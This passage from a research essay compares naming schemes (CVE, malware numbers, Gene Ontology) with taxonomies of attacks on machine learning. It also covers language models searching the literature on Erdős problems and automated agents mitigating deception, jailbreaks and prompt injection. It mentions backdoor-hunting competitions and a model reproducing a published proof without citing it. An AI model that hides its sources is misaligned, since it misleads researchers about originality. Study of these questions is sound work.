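Mann and Christey expected that a group of companies and universities, or a neutral authority, would have to run the list, because security companies had commercial interests in their own databases. CVE now has such a group. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026) lists attendees from MITRE, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), GitHub and other companies. Hundreds of organizations can also assign CVE numbers, so MITRE does not have to process every flaw.

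The program's funding is less widely spread, because CISA pays MITRE to run it. On April 15, 2025, MITRE warned the board that its contract would expire the next day. CISA extended the contract at the last moment. Some board members responded by setting up a foundation that they hoped could take over the program and make it less dependent on one government.

In June 2026, DiMolfetta reported a plan to write CISA’s role in a cyber vulnerability program into law (*Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program*, 2026). Two months later, DiMolfetta reported that officials feared rigid rules would make the program harder to adapt (*A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*, 2026).

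Adding detail to the list has also remained difficult. In September 2026, CISA published a plan to improve the data while the number of vulnerabilities was rising (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program*). Skeptical experts pointed out that the plan did not deal with identifiers for the affected software and that CISA had not released its baseline figures (Starks, 2026, *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*). Mann and Christey had avoided a similar problem in 1999 by leaving out the operating system.

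### Why malware numbers failed

Antivirus companies had the same trouble with names for viruses, worms and other malware. In 2004 several of them joined the US government in planning a scheme modeled on CVE. Virus Bulletin's *Standardised malware naming for the new year* (2004) quotes the letter in which they promised to build on "the success of CVE". Kuo and Beck (2005), in *The Common Malware Enumeration (CME) initiative*, explain that the scheme was meant to give each threat a unique identifier.

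Common Malware Enumeration (CME) opened to the public in October 2005 with numbers for 23 worms and viruses. Antivirus researchers criticized it at a conference the same day. eWeek's *Malware Naming Plan Gets Chilly Reception* (2005) reports that one of them, Vesselin Bontchev, called it "impossible to achieve". Jimmy Kuo, who helped run the scheme, conceded that antivirus programs identify threats in different ways. One attack might therefore get several numbers, or several attacks might share one.

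Bontchev also said that 73% of software vulnerabilities had no CVE number. If he was right, CVE survived despite omitting most vulnerabilities, so incompleteness alone does not explain why CME failed.

Timing was a bigger problem, because in most outbreaks people needed a name within hours and were already using other names by the time CME assigned a number. Seltzer (2006), in *CME Malware Naming System Never Had a Chance*, lists six companies' names for one worm, including MyWife, Nyxem, Blackmal and Tearec. The worm's shared number, CME-24, got some use because the worm would not delete files until a later date, which left time for the number to spread.

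Some faults were easier to fix. In early December 2005, *CME in Practice* (Schneier, 2005) passed on a complaint that CME's entries did not link to the antivirus companies' pages. Two weeks later, MITRE announced such links (*News & Events (2005 Archive)*, 2005).

MITRE eventually closed the scheme. MITRE's *Common Malware Enumeration (CME™)* attributes the closure to a shift in late 2006 from worldwide malware outbreaks to targeted attacks, which caused less public confusion. This is only part of the explanation, because Seltzer had already written by March 2006 that CME numbers usually came too late and that 2005 had seen few major outbreaks.

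CVE had two advantages over shared naming schemes for malware. A vulnerability can remain exploitable for years, until everyone has installed the fix, so its number is useful even if it arrives late. People can also check whether two reports describe the same flaw, for example by testing whether the same fix resolves both. Matching reports is harder for malware, because malware writers release many slight variants and antivirus companies group them differently.

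Machine learning defenses would benefit from shared identifiers, as vulnerabilities do, but as with malware, someone must decide which ones count as the same. An identifier for adversarial training would have been useful at any time in the past decade, but researchers would have had to decide whether it should cover training on altered images, altered word embeddings and altered activations.

### Matching the names of hacker groups

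Security companies also give their own names to hacker groups. Microsoft calls one Russian group Midnight Blizzard, CrowdStrike calls it Cozy Bear, and many others call it APT29. In June 2025 Microsoft and CrowdStrike published a guide that matches the names they use for the same groups. CrowdStrike said the two companies had already resolved naming differences for more than 80 groups.

They did not try to agree on a single name for each group. A company usually identifies a group from the attacks it has seen, so two companies with different customers may divide the same attacks into different groups. A table of matches lets each company keep its own records. The table takes little work to start, but someone has to revise it whenever a company splits or merges a group, and it becomes more complicated as more companies join. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of whether the guide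 has helped anyone respond to attacks faster.

### Finding genes that do the same job

Biologists had a problem closer to that of machine learning researchers, because they wanted to find things that do the same job under different names. By the late 1990s they knew that many genes work in much the same way in very different species, but the databases for yeast, fruit flies and mice each used different terms to describe genes. The people who ran these three databases jointly started the Gene Ontology, which Michael Ashburner and colleagues presented in 2000.

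The Gene Ontology does not rename genes. It provides standard terms in three separate vocabularies, and database staff attach the terms to genes. One vocabulary covers what a gene's product does at the molecular level, another covers the larger process it contributes to, and the third covers where in the cell it works. A search might work like this:

1. A curator reads about an experiment in which the yeast gene MSH2 helped correct copying errors in DNA, and tags the gene "mismatch repair".
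2. Another curator gives the same tag to the fruit fly's version of the gene, which is called *spellchecker1*.
3. The vocabulary lists mismatch repair as a kind of DNA repair.
4. A biologist who searches for DNA repair finds both genes without knowing either name.

Each tag also has a code for the evidence behind it, such as an experiment, a similar DNA sequence or an automatic prediction.

Machine learning researchers could copy this design by using separate terms for how a defense works, which threat it addresses and what it guarantees. ONION and the 2023 jailbreak filters would then share a term for using perplexity but have different terms for the threat. A researcher could find both under the shared term without assuming that they were the same defense. Evidence codes could distinguish between mathematical proofs, tests against adaptive attacks and tests against a fixed set of old attacks.

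The Gene Ontology takes a lot of upkeep. Paid curators read papers, attach terms to genes, and add or retire terms as biologists learn more. The vocabulary now has about 40,000 terms, and biologists routinely use it to interpret experiments that produce long lists of genes. This use does not show how much repeated work the vocabulary has prevented. A gene may also lack a term only because nobody has studied the gene or attached the term yet.

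### Comparing psychological tests by meaning

Psychologists have tried to find mismatched names automatically. Wulff and Mata (2025), in *Semantic embeddings reveal and address taxonomic incommensurability in psychological measurement*, used a public collection of personality questionnaires with 4,452 statements, such as "dislike routine". The statements form 459 scales, each meant to measure a trait, with 277 different labels among them.

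Wulff and Mata further trained a language model on 200,000 pairs of personality statements, then used it to turn every statement into an embedding that represents its meaning. They averaged the embeddings of the statements in each scale, embedded the scales' labels separately, and calculated how similar each pair of scales was in labels and in statements. A pair with similar labels but different statements is a candidate for the jingle fallacy, and a pair with different labels but similar statements is a candidate for the jangle fallacy.

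To decide what counted as similar, they assumed the collection measures between 5 and 100 distinct traits. With five equally common traits, about one pair in five would measure the same one, so they treated the least similar 80% of pairs as different. With 100 traits, about one pair in 100 would match, so they treated the most similar 1% as the same.

| Mismatch | Similarity of labels | Similarity of statements | Candidates |
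|---|---|---|---|
| Jingle | At least 0.50 | At most 0.37 | 340 |
| Jangle | At most 0.25 | At least 0.64 | 164 |

The 504 candidates make up about one in 200 of all possible pairs. For example, a scale for "conscientiousness" and one for "organization" shared seven statements, including "follow a schedule". A scale for "happiness" closely resembled one for "forcefulness" because both included items about confidence and self-doubt. By this count, jingle is twice as common as jangle, although psychologists have focused mostly on jangle.

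Wulff and Mata then had a program group similar scales and give each group the closest label. With 68 labels instead of 277, the number of mismatches fell to 228. They report this as a 58% reduction from 540, but it would be 55% from the 504 candidates they report earlier. Of the 228 remaining mismatches, 215 were jingle, because merging labels removes jangle more easily than jingle. With 150 labels, the total fell further, to 154.

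The improvement is partly built into the method, because the program used embeddings to match labels to statements, and Wulff and Mata counted the mismatches with the same embeddings. They also tested the embeddings against people's answers, which is better evidence. For scales whose data the model had not seen in training, the predicted correlations between scales correlated with the actual ones at 0.63 on average.

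*The Prediction-Measurement Gap* (2026) objects that the thresholds are "largely arbitrary". Wulff and Mata also call them arbitrary, but found that the proportion of jingle to jangle stayed similar when they tried others. Yanitski and Westbury (2026), in *semanticfa*, found a different weakness when they used another language model to embed a 50-item questionnaire. Oppositely worded statements about the same trait had an average similarity of 0.58, and statements about different traits had 0.57, so the embeddings failed to show that the opposite statements were about the same trait. A program that compared descriptions of defenses might make a similar mistake if one group wrote about increasing robustness and another about reducing vulnerability.

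The table compares the five remedies.

| Remedy | Problem | Mechanism | Upkeep | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE | Several names for one software flaw | A number and a description | A US-funded program, with many organizations assigning numbers | More than 230 products and services in its compatibility program by 2006 |
| CME | Several names for one virus or worm | A number for each major threat | MITRE and antivirus companies | Closed |
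| Microsoft and CrowdStrike's guide | Several names for one hacker group | A table of matching names | The companies | More than 80 groups matched, no known measure of benefit |
| Gene Ontology | Different descriptions of the same gene function | Standard terms attached to genes | Paid curators | Routine use in biology |
| Wulff and Mata's method | Psychological scales with misleading labels | Comparison of embeddings | New data and expert checks | 58% fewer mismatches by its own measure |

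### Taxonomies of attacks on machine learning

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tried to standardize the vocabulary of machine learning security since 2019. Its first draft, *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tabassi, Burns and colleagues, 2019), sorted the subject into attacks, defenses and consequences and included a glossary. It was meant to help researchers choose "the correct and standardized terminology" for their own reports.

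Tabassi and colleagues built the draft from more than a dozen surveys found through keyword searches, and picked the terms that appeared most common. One of their main sources was Biggio and Roli's history, so the draft drew on the older security research that many papers on deep networks had missed. But keyword searches can miss defenses that go by other names. The draft also excluded accidental failures, which left out much of AI safety.

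The taxonomy listed "robust statistics" among the defenses against poisoned training data. Naming the defense after its field of origin could have helped researchers find older work, since Rousseeuw had developed least trimmed squares in that field decades before TRIM.

NIST replaced the draft with a new one in March 2023 and has since revised it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) is the current edition. Its six authors come from NIST, a university, Cisco, and the British and American government institutes for AI safety and security. One of them, Alina Oprea, co-wrote the TRIM paper. The report classifies attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Like the 2019 draft, it is meant to establish "a common language".

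Two other schemes are aimed more at practitioners. MITRE ATLAS, which began in 2020 under another name, catalogs attack techniques and includes case studies. It is modeled on ATT&CK, a catalog of hackers' methods that many security teams already use. OWASP, a nonprofit that works on software security, has published a list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models since 2023.

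These schemes disagree on the distinction between jailbreaks and prompt injection, which is one of the most important in the field. ATLAS has separate entries for the two. OWASP's 2025 list treats jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. NIST's 2024 edition discussed jailbreaks under "direct prompt injection", but the 2025 edition changed the heading to "direct prompting attacks" and kept "indirect prompt injection" for instructions hidden in outside material. Two researchers could therefore both use an official term correctly and mean different things by it.

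The taxonomies also classify attacks in more detail than defenses. ATLAS lists defenses under broad headings such as "Input restoration", which covers methods that process an input to undo an attacker's changes. Image purification and prompt paraphrasing would both fit under that heading, which might help someone who knew about one find the other. It would not help much with finding the closest earlier version of a particular method.

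It is easier to show that the three schemes have been published than that researchers use them. NIST maintains and revises its taxonomy, and security specialists clearly know ATLAS and OWASP, but there seems to be no study of whether researchers who use any of the three schemes miss fewer earlier defenses. Attacks still had many names in the papers that Iyer and colleagues studied, but this is weak evidence against the schemes, which mostly name types of attack rather than individual attack programs.

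### Where experts rank a taxonomy

For *AI Security Priorities* (July 2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked experts what the field should do first. The resulting agenda lists a standard taxonomy ninth among the ten most cost-effective projects but does not include it among the ten most important.

The ranking started with 68 possible projects. Fourteen experts at a workshop rated their importance from 1 to 5, though they could skip projects. The researchers converted the ratings to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, so that a 5 counted ten times as much as a 4. Seven other experts estimated the effort each project would take, and two researchers counted existing efforts. They then calculated

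cost-effectiveness = average importance / (average effort × (existing efforts + 1)).

The taxonomy had an average importance of 15.2, less than half that of any project in the top ten for importance. Its cost-effectiveness was 0.51, compared with 2.29 for the highest-ranked project, a collection of trusted tools and guidance. It came tenth by score but was listed ninth because the list left out a project that was also among the most important.

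The taxonomy's place in the top ten probably depended on one expert's rating. The published average importance of 15.2 and the reported spread fit ratings of one 5, five 4s, two 3s and two 2s from ten experts. These ratings convert to scores totaling 152, of which the single 5 contributes 100. If that expert had given a 4, the average importance would have been 6.2 and the cost-effectiveness about 0.21, far below the top ten.

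The experts rated a project to clarify what "AI security" means and how it relates to terms such as "alignment", "control" and "trustworthiness", rather than a project to build a shared list of defenses. Gekker and colleagues suggest a glossary that records competing definitions, workshops for researchers from different communities, and tests of whether new definitions help people understand each other. Better definitions could help these communities talk to each other, but someone designing a perplexity filter would not learn from them that ONION exists.

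### Fixing the wrong categories

The agenda also warns against "premature standardization", which can suppress useful differences in how researchers think. Some disagreements about words reflect disagreements about the subject. For example, researchers who consider deceptive alignment a kind of trojan expect different methods to work than researchers who consider it a separate problem. A standard definition could make one group's view look official without settling which group is right. Sterner (2022) describes the value of ambiguity in scientific language as a central issue for anyone who wants to share data.

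NIST's 2019 draft shows how quickly categories can become outdated. It divided attacks on finished models into evasion and "oracle" attacks, which use a model's answers to learn about the model or its training data. It had no category for prompt injection because nobody named it until 2022. A prompt injection hidden in an email might count as evasion, but the defenses the draft listed for finished models, such as making the model more robust or encrypting data, would not have led anyone to information-flow control. If funders and reviewers had treated the draft as final, researchers might have spent even longer trying to fix the model.

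This objection applies less to a plain list. Mann and Christey argued that the first names for software flaws could be imperfect, as long as the community was willing to revise them. They gave the example of the grizzly and the Kodiak bear. People could keep using both names after zoologists decided that the bears belonged to one species. Similarly, Gekker and colleagues recommend simple tags over a formal taxonomy for their collection of tools. A list of defenses could give each method a permanent number, a description and links to papers from every community. Researchers could then change the tags without breaking the links.

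Someone would still have to decide when two defenses should share a number. Security companies had commercial reasons to protect their own names for vulnerabilities, but they adopted CVE partly because customers wanted to compare products. Researchers also have a reason to protect their own names, since a new method is easier to publish than a variation on an old one, and they have no customers asking for a shared number. Conferences and journals could create that demand by asking researchers who submit a defense to cite the closest entry on the list and explain how their method differs.

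## Cross-field reviews, joint venues and machine literature search

A shared list of defenses helps only after someone notices that two communities are working on related problems. In 1986 Don Swanson, a mathematician and information scientist, noticed a connection like this between two areas of medicine. He called such connections "undiscovered public knowledge", which *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* explains as published findings that go unnoticed because researchers in different fields do not know of one another.

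### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

People with Raynaud's syndrome lose circulation in their fingers and toes when they get cold. *EpiphaNet*, which describes a search tool for medical researchers, gives the steps that led Swanson to a possible treatment:

1. He searched for articles on Raynaud's. A few reported that patients had unusually thick blood and stiff red blood cells.
2. He then searched for articles on these blood properties whose titles did not mention Raynaud's. Some reported that fish oil in the diet made blood thinner and red cells more flexible.
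3. He combined the two findings into a hypothesis that nobody had published, that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's.

*A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow* adds another link: patients' platelets tend to clump, and a fatty acid in fish oil reduces clumping. Swanson connected 25 articles on fish oil with 34 on Raynaud's. The references in one group did not lead to the other, so a reader who followed citations would have missed the connection.

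Ralph DiGiacomo, Joel Kremer and Dhiraj Shah soon tested fish oil on Raynaud's in a trial of 32 patients. *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) reports that after six weeks, patients who took it lasted a median of 46.5 minutes in the cold before an attack, up from 31.3. Only patients with the primary form, which has no underlying disease, benefited. Five of the 11 primary patients on fish oil stopped having attacks in the test, compared with one of nine on olive oil. The paper gives a p-value of 0.05 for this difference, but Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives about 0.16, so chance could easily explain it.

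Swanson took the trial as evidence that unconnected literatures can contain new knowledge. The evidence is weak, and no larger trial seems to have settled the question. The three researchers may also have had the idea on their own, since Kremer had already tested fish oil on rheumatoid arthritis.

Swanson later linked magnesium to migraine in the same way, but this time someone had already published evidence of the link. According to *Literature-based Resurrection of Neglected Medical Discoveries*, H. Vosgerau reported in 1973 that magnesium injections quickly stopped migraine attacks in ten patients. Only two articles cited the report in the next 15 years. In 1987 a title search for "migraine" and "magnesium" would have found it, but only someone who already suspected a connection would have searched for both words.

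Early programs gave little help in choosing the words. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* describes one that ranked everything indirectly connected to Raynaud's by the number of shared relationships, which put fish oil 1,025th.

Swanson looked for pairs of literatures that complete each other's argument. CaMeL fits this pattern because it combined older research on tracking untrusted data with newer research on prompt injection. Checking whether a new perplexity filter resembles an older one requires a different kind of search, for work that makes the same argument in different words.

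### Reviews that translate terms

In machine learning, most of this translation has come from review papers. In 2012 Jose Moreno-Torres and colleagues reviewed research on dataset shift, which occurs when the data a model is used on differ from its training data. They complained that researchers used different names for the same concept and the same name for different concepts, which psychologists call jangle and jingle, respectively. Names for the general problem included "concept drift", "changing environments" and "fracture points".

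The review kept "dataset shift" as the general name and divided it into types according to which probabilities change. In the table, x is an input and y is its correct label.

| Term | What changes | What stays the same | Example for a spam filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(x) | P(y given x) | People start writing about new topics |
| Prior probability shift | P(y) | P(x given y) | The share of spam doubles |
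| Concept shift | The relation between x and y | P(x) or P(y) | People start to report a newsletter they used to want |

Moreno-Torres and colleagues also discussed spam filtering and intrusion detection, where an adversary causes the shift, so their review could have led a reader from statistics to security research. The three narrower terms are now common, but all of them predate the review, which did not settle the general name. Many researchers now say "distribution shift", and "concept drift" is still common in work on data streams.

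Two surveys from October 2021, one led by Jingkang Yang and the other by Mohammadreza Salehi, did similar work for models that must recognize unfamiliar inputs. Yixuan Li co-wrote both, so they are not a multiple discovery. The table applies the distinctions from Yang's survey to a model trained on cats and dogs.

| Term | Task |
|---|---|
| Anomaly detection | Flag anything abnormal, which may include a damaged photo of a cat |
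| Novelty detection | Flag a horse, without having to tell cats from dogs |
| Open-set recognition | Flag a horse, and tell cats from dogs |
| Out-of-distribution detection | Almost the same as open-set recognition |

Open-set recognition and out-of-distribution detection differ mainly in how researchers test them. For open-set recognition, they usually hold back some classes of a dataset and treat those as unknown, while for out-of-distribution detection they usually take the unknown images from another dataset. A newcomer who knew only one name could easily miss methods published under the other.

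In 2024 a follow-up survey by Atsuyuki Miyai, Yang, Li and others reported that some of these fields had merged or become inactive, and that models trained on both images and text had made the boundaries less clear again. This is the judgment of people who had helped define those boundaries, and the new models may have done more than the surveys to bring the fields together. Measuring the surveys' own effect would require a yearly count of how often papers that use one term cite papers that use another, and there seems to be no such count for either subject.

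In a 2025 review, *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild*, Lent, Galinkin and colleagues checked 80 papers on attacks and defenses from NLP venues against the ethical norms of computer security. One norm is coordinated disclosure, in which researchers tell a vendor about a flaw and allow time for a fix before they publish. Lent and colleagues found that few of the papers followed this norm or planned ahead to minimize harm. They blame this on the two fields having developed in "separate silos".

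The review did not apply the same checks to papers from security conferences, so it cannot show how much the two fields differ. Its sample may also leave out the NLP researchers who know least about security, because every search that produced it included the word "security".

### Joint venues

The IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML), first held in 2023, was meant to give researchers on these subjects a shared venue. In 2024 it hosted a competition, run by Stephen Casper's group, to find trojans in an image classifier with interpretability tools. In another competition, teams searched for backdoors in safety-trained language models. Both introduced a security audience to problems that interest AI safety researchers, which is some evidence that the two fields are mixing. But the conference is small, and researchers who attend the same talks do not necessarily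 cite one another.

BlackboxNLP, the NLP workshop on interpretability, held a panel on mechanistic interpretability in 2023, when the dispute over reinvented methods was at its height. NLP and mechanistic interpretability researchers have since grown closer, but the panel was one of many contacts between them, so nobody can tell how much it contributed.

### GPT-5 and the Erdős problems

With a language model, researchers can search for an idea without knowing what another field calls it. The best-known test involves the hundreds of unsolved problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős left across his papers. Thomas Bloom lists them online. His label "open" roughly means that at least one mathematician has looked for a published solution and not found one.

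*Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) reports that mathematicians gave OpenAI's GPT-5 a link to or a screenshot of each open problem and told it to search online for a solution, regardless of the problem's listed status. GPT-5 found published solutions to ten of the nearly 700 problems listed as open.

Problem 515 had stayed hidden because of its vocabulary. Erdős asked about a function f that is smooth everywhere on the complex plane and is not a polynomial. He wanted to know whether some path to infinity keeps the integral of |f|^(−λ) finite for every positive λ. A 1984 paper had studied integrals of e^(−F), where F is any "subharmonic" function, one whose value at the center of a circle is never more than its average around the circle. Since

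|f|^(−λ) = e^(−λ log|f|),

and log|f| is subharmonic, the paper's result covers Erdős's question. But the paper mentions neither Erdős nor the problem, so a search for the problem's own words would probably have missed it. Another solution was in a side comment in a 1961 paper, and most of the proof was in an earlier paper in German.

eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* reports that the mathematician Mark Sellke first described the ten problems, correctly, as "listed as open". Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, then posted that GPT-5 had solved ten "previously unsolved" problems. Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", because GPT-5 had found papers he did not know about. *Did OpenAI’s latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* (Nusca, 2025) reports that the post came down and that OpenAI staff who had spread it apologized. Bloom still thought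 the literature search impressive.

GPT-5's search also missed many published solutions. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes a December 2025 run of a Google DeepMind system on the 700 problems then listed as open. Thirteen of its answers correctly addressed what Erdős had meant to ask. Five of these seemed to be new, and the other eight problems already had published solutions. The system found five of those solutions in the literature and worked out the other three itself before people found them there. If all eight of those problems were on the list in October, GPT-5 had found at most 10 of 18 published solutions, or 56%. At that rate, one failed search is weak evidence that a problem is still open, though mathematicians have begun to post failed AI searches as a sign of this. Newer models may well do better.

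### When a model does not name its source

The same tools can also produce rediscoveries. The computer scientists Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan asked GPT-5 about a problem in coding theory that had interested them for years. After several wrong attempts, it gave an elegant proof of half the answer, and they worked out the other half themselves. They then learned that Noga Alon had posted the whole result nearly three years earlier, including the same proof that GPT-5 had given. When they later asked GPT-5 Pro what was known about the question, it named Alon's paper. GPT-5 had not mentioned the paper when they first asked for an answer rather than for earlier work.

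Feng and colleagues call this danger "subconscious plagiarism". It resembles cryptomnesia in people and makes independence hard to judge. The team classed its three repeated solutions as independent rediscoveries because the system's reasoning logs showed no copying, but conceded that the system might have absorbed them in training. Checking for earlier solutions and confirming that each answer addressed the intended problem took longer than any other step. The number of apparently new solutions fell from nine to five during these checks. By August 2026, Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) put the number at four.

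On Christmas morning in 2025, Kevin Barreto posted a proof of Problem 333 by a later version of GPT-5 and said this was, to the best of his knowledge, the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved on its own. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the problem in a 1977 paper. DeepMind's system had found a published solution earlier that month. Barreto asked everyone on Bloom's site to search the literature more carefully and said it was the second time he had made this mistake.

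In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture using ideas from a distant branch of mathematics, which no one had successfully applied to the problem before. This went further than Swanson's method, because the model had to construct the proof as well as find the connection. Mathematicians then used related techniques to settle other questions.

The same ability should help researchers find earlier defenses. A researcher could describe a filter that deletes any word whose removal makes a text more predictable, and a model could find ONION from that description alone. Checking the match would take more judgment than checking whether a paper solves an Erdős problem, because two defenses may overlap only partly.

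### Which papers models cite

A model that has found an earlier paper may still leave it out of the reference list. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave lists of 30 papers to 11 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The papers were drawn at random from 120 on a single machine learning technique. Each model had to write a short review or position piece that cited at most ten papers from its list. The titles and abstracts were real, but the researchers invented the authors' names, shuffled the years and hid the citation counts, so the models could not simply pick famous work.

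Under random choice, the 12 most cited papers would get 15.6% of the citations, but they got between 23.3% and 30.2% of the models' citations. The number of papers a model never cited ranged from 2 to 20, although each paper came up about 30 times. If a model picked 10 out of 30 papers at random each time, the chance of it missing a given paper 30 times in a row would be about 1 in 190,000.

Models from different companies also mostly favored the same papers. The best mixture of models still had 55% of the excess concentration, so asking a second company's model would correct only part of the bias. If models tend to pass over the abstract of a paper on an old defense, many authors who rely on them will miss that defense.

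Favoring some papers is reasonable if they are more relevant. Alemohammad and colleagues therefore gave 53 of the same tasks to eight human experts. The experts' choices were close to random, with 18.9% of citations going to the top tenth. But one person did 41 of the 53 tasks, so the comparison is weak evidence about experts in general. The study also covers only one topic and does not test whether models can find papers.

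Without the limit of ten citations, the models cited 22 to 27 of the 30 papers, and their choices were statistically indistinguishable from random ones. The bias is therefore probably worst when a model picks a few references for a finished paper, and milder when a researcher asks for every similar method.

### Automated researchers

AI agents now also invent defenses. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had teams of five agents try to reduce ten failures, including deception, jailbreaks and prompt injection, in small open models. Before each run, four other agents surveyed the literature and wrote a short recipe for each method they found. Every proposal had to discuss at least five earlier works before the agent could test it.

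The main experiments compared the agents' methods with the original models and with 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, but not with published methods. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven failures for which the researchers had submitted one. The researchers had up to eight hours per idea and could not revise it after a test, while the agents' winner was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. The results therefore show that the agents' methods work on these tests, but not whether they improve on published ones.

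Chen and colleagues checked for novelty by having language models search the web and score each idea from 1 to 100. The winning method against sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) scored 39, and the human ideas scored 36. A score from 21 to 40 meant a close variant of a published method or an obvious combination of known ones. This is consistent with the agents' proposals on sycophancy, 98% of which built on one approach from 2023. The agents acknowledged adapting most of these methods from earlier work, but the judges could miss the same relevant earlier work as the agents.

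In two extra runs, the researchers accepted only proposals that a judge found surprising. In a separate audit, the resulting method did much better than the ordinary winner on power seeking and worse on sycophancy. Access to a literature survey also seemed to help. Without internet access, agents working on sycophancy closed 29.4% of the gap to a perfect score with the survey and 20.7% without it. Each figure comes from a single run, and repeated runs of the same setup differed by more than these two figures do.

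The agents also did not test with adaptive attacks, the stricter test that earlier work on broken defenses recommends. The jailbreak benchmarks included stored attacks from GCG and PAIR, and the audit used a model that invented new scenarios without tailoring them to the defense.

The rules also limited what the agents could borrow from other fields, because every method had to produce a retrained model. An agent working on prompt injection could have read Denning's 1976 paper on information flow, but it could not have submitted a system like CaMeL, which involves no retraining.
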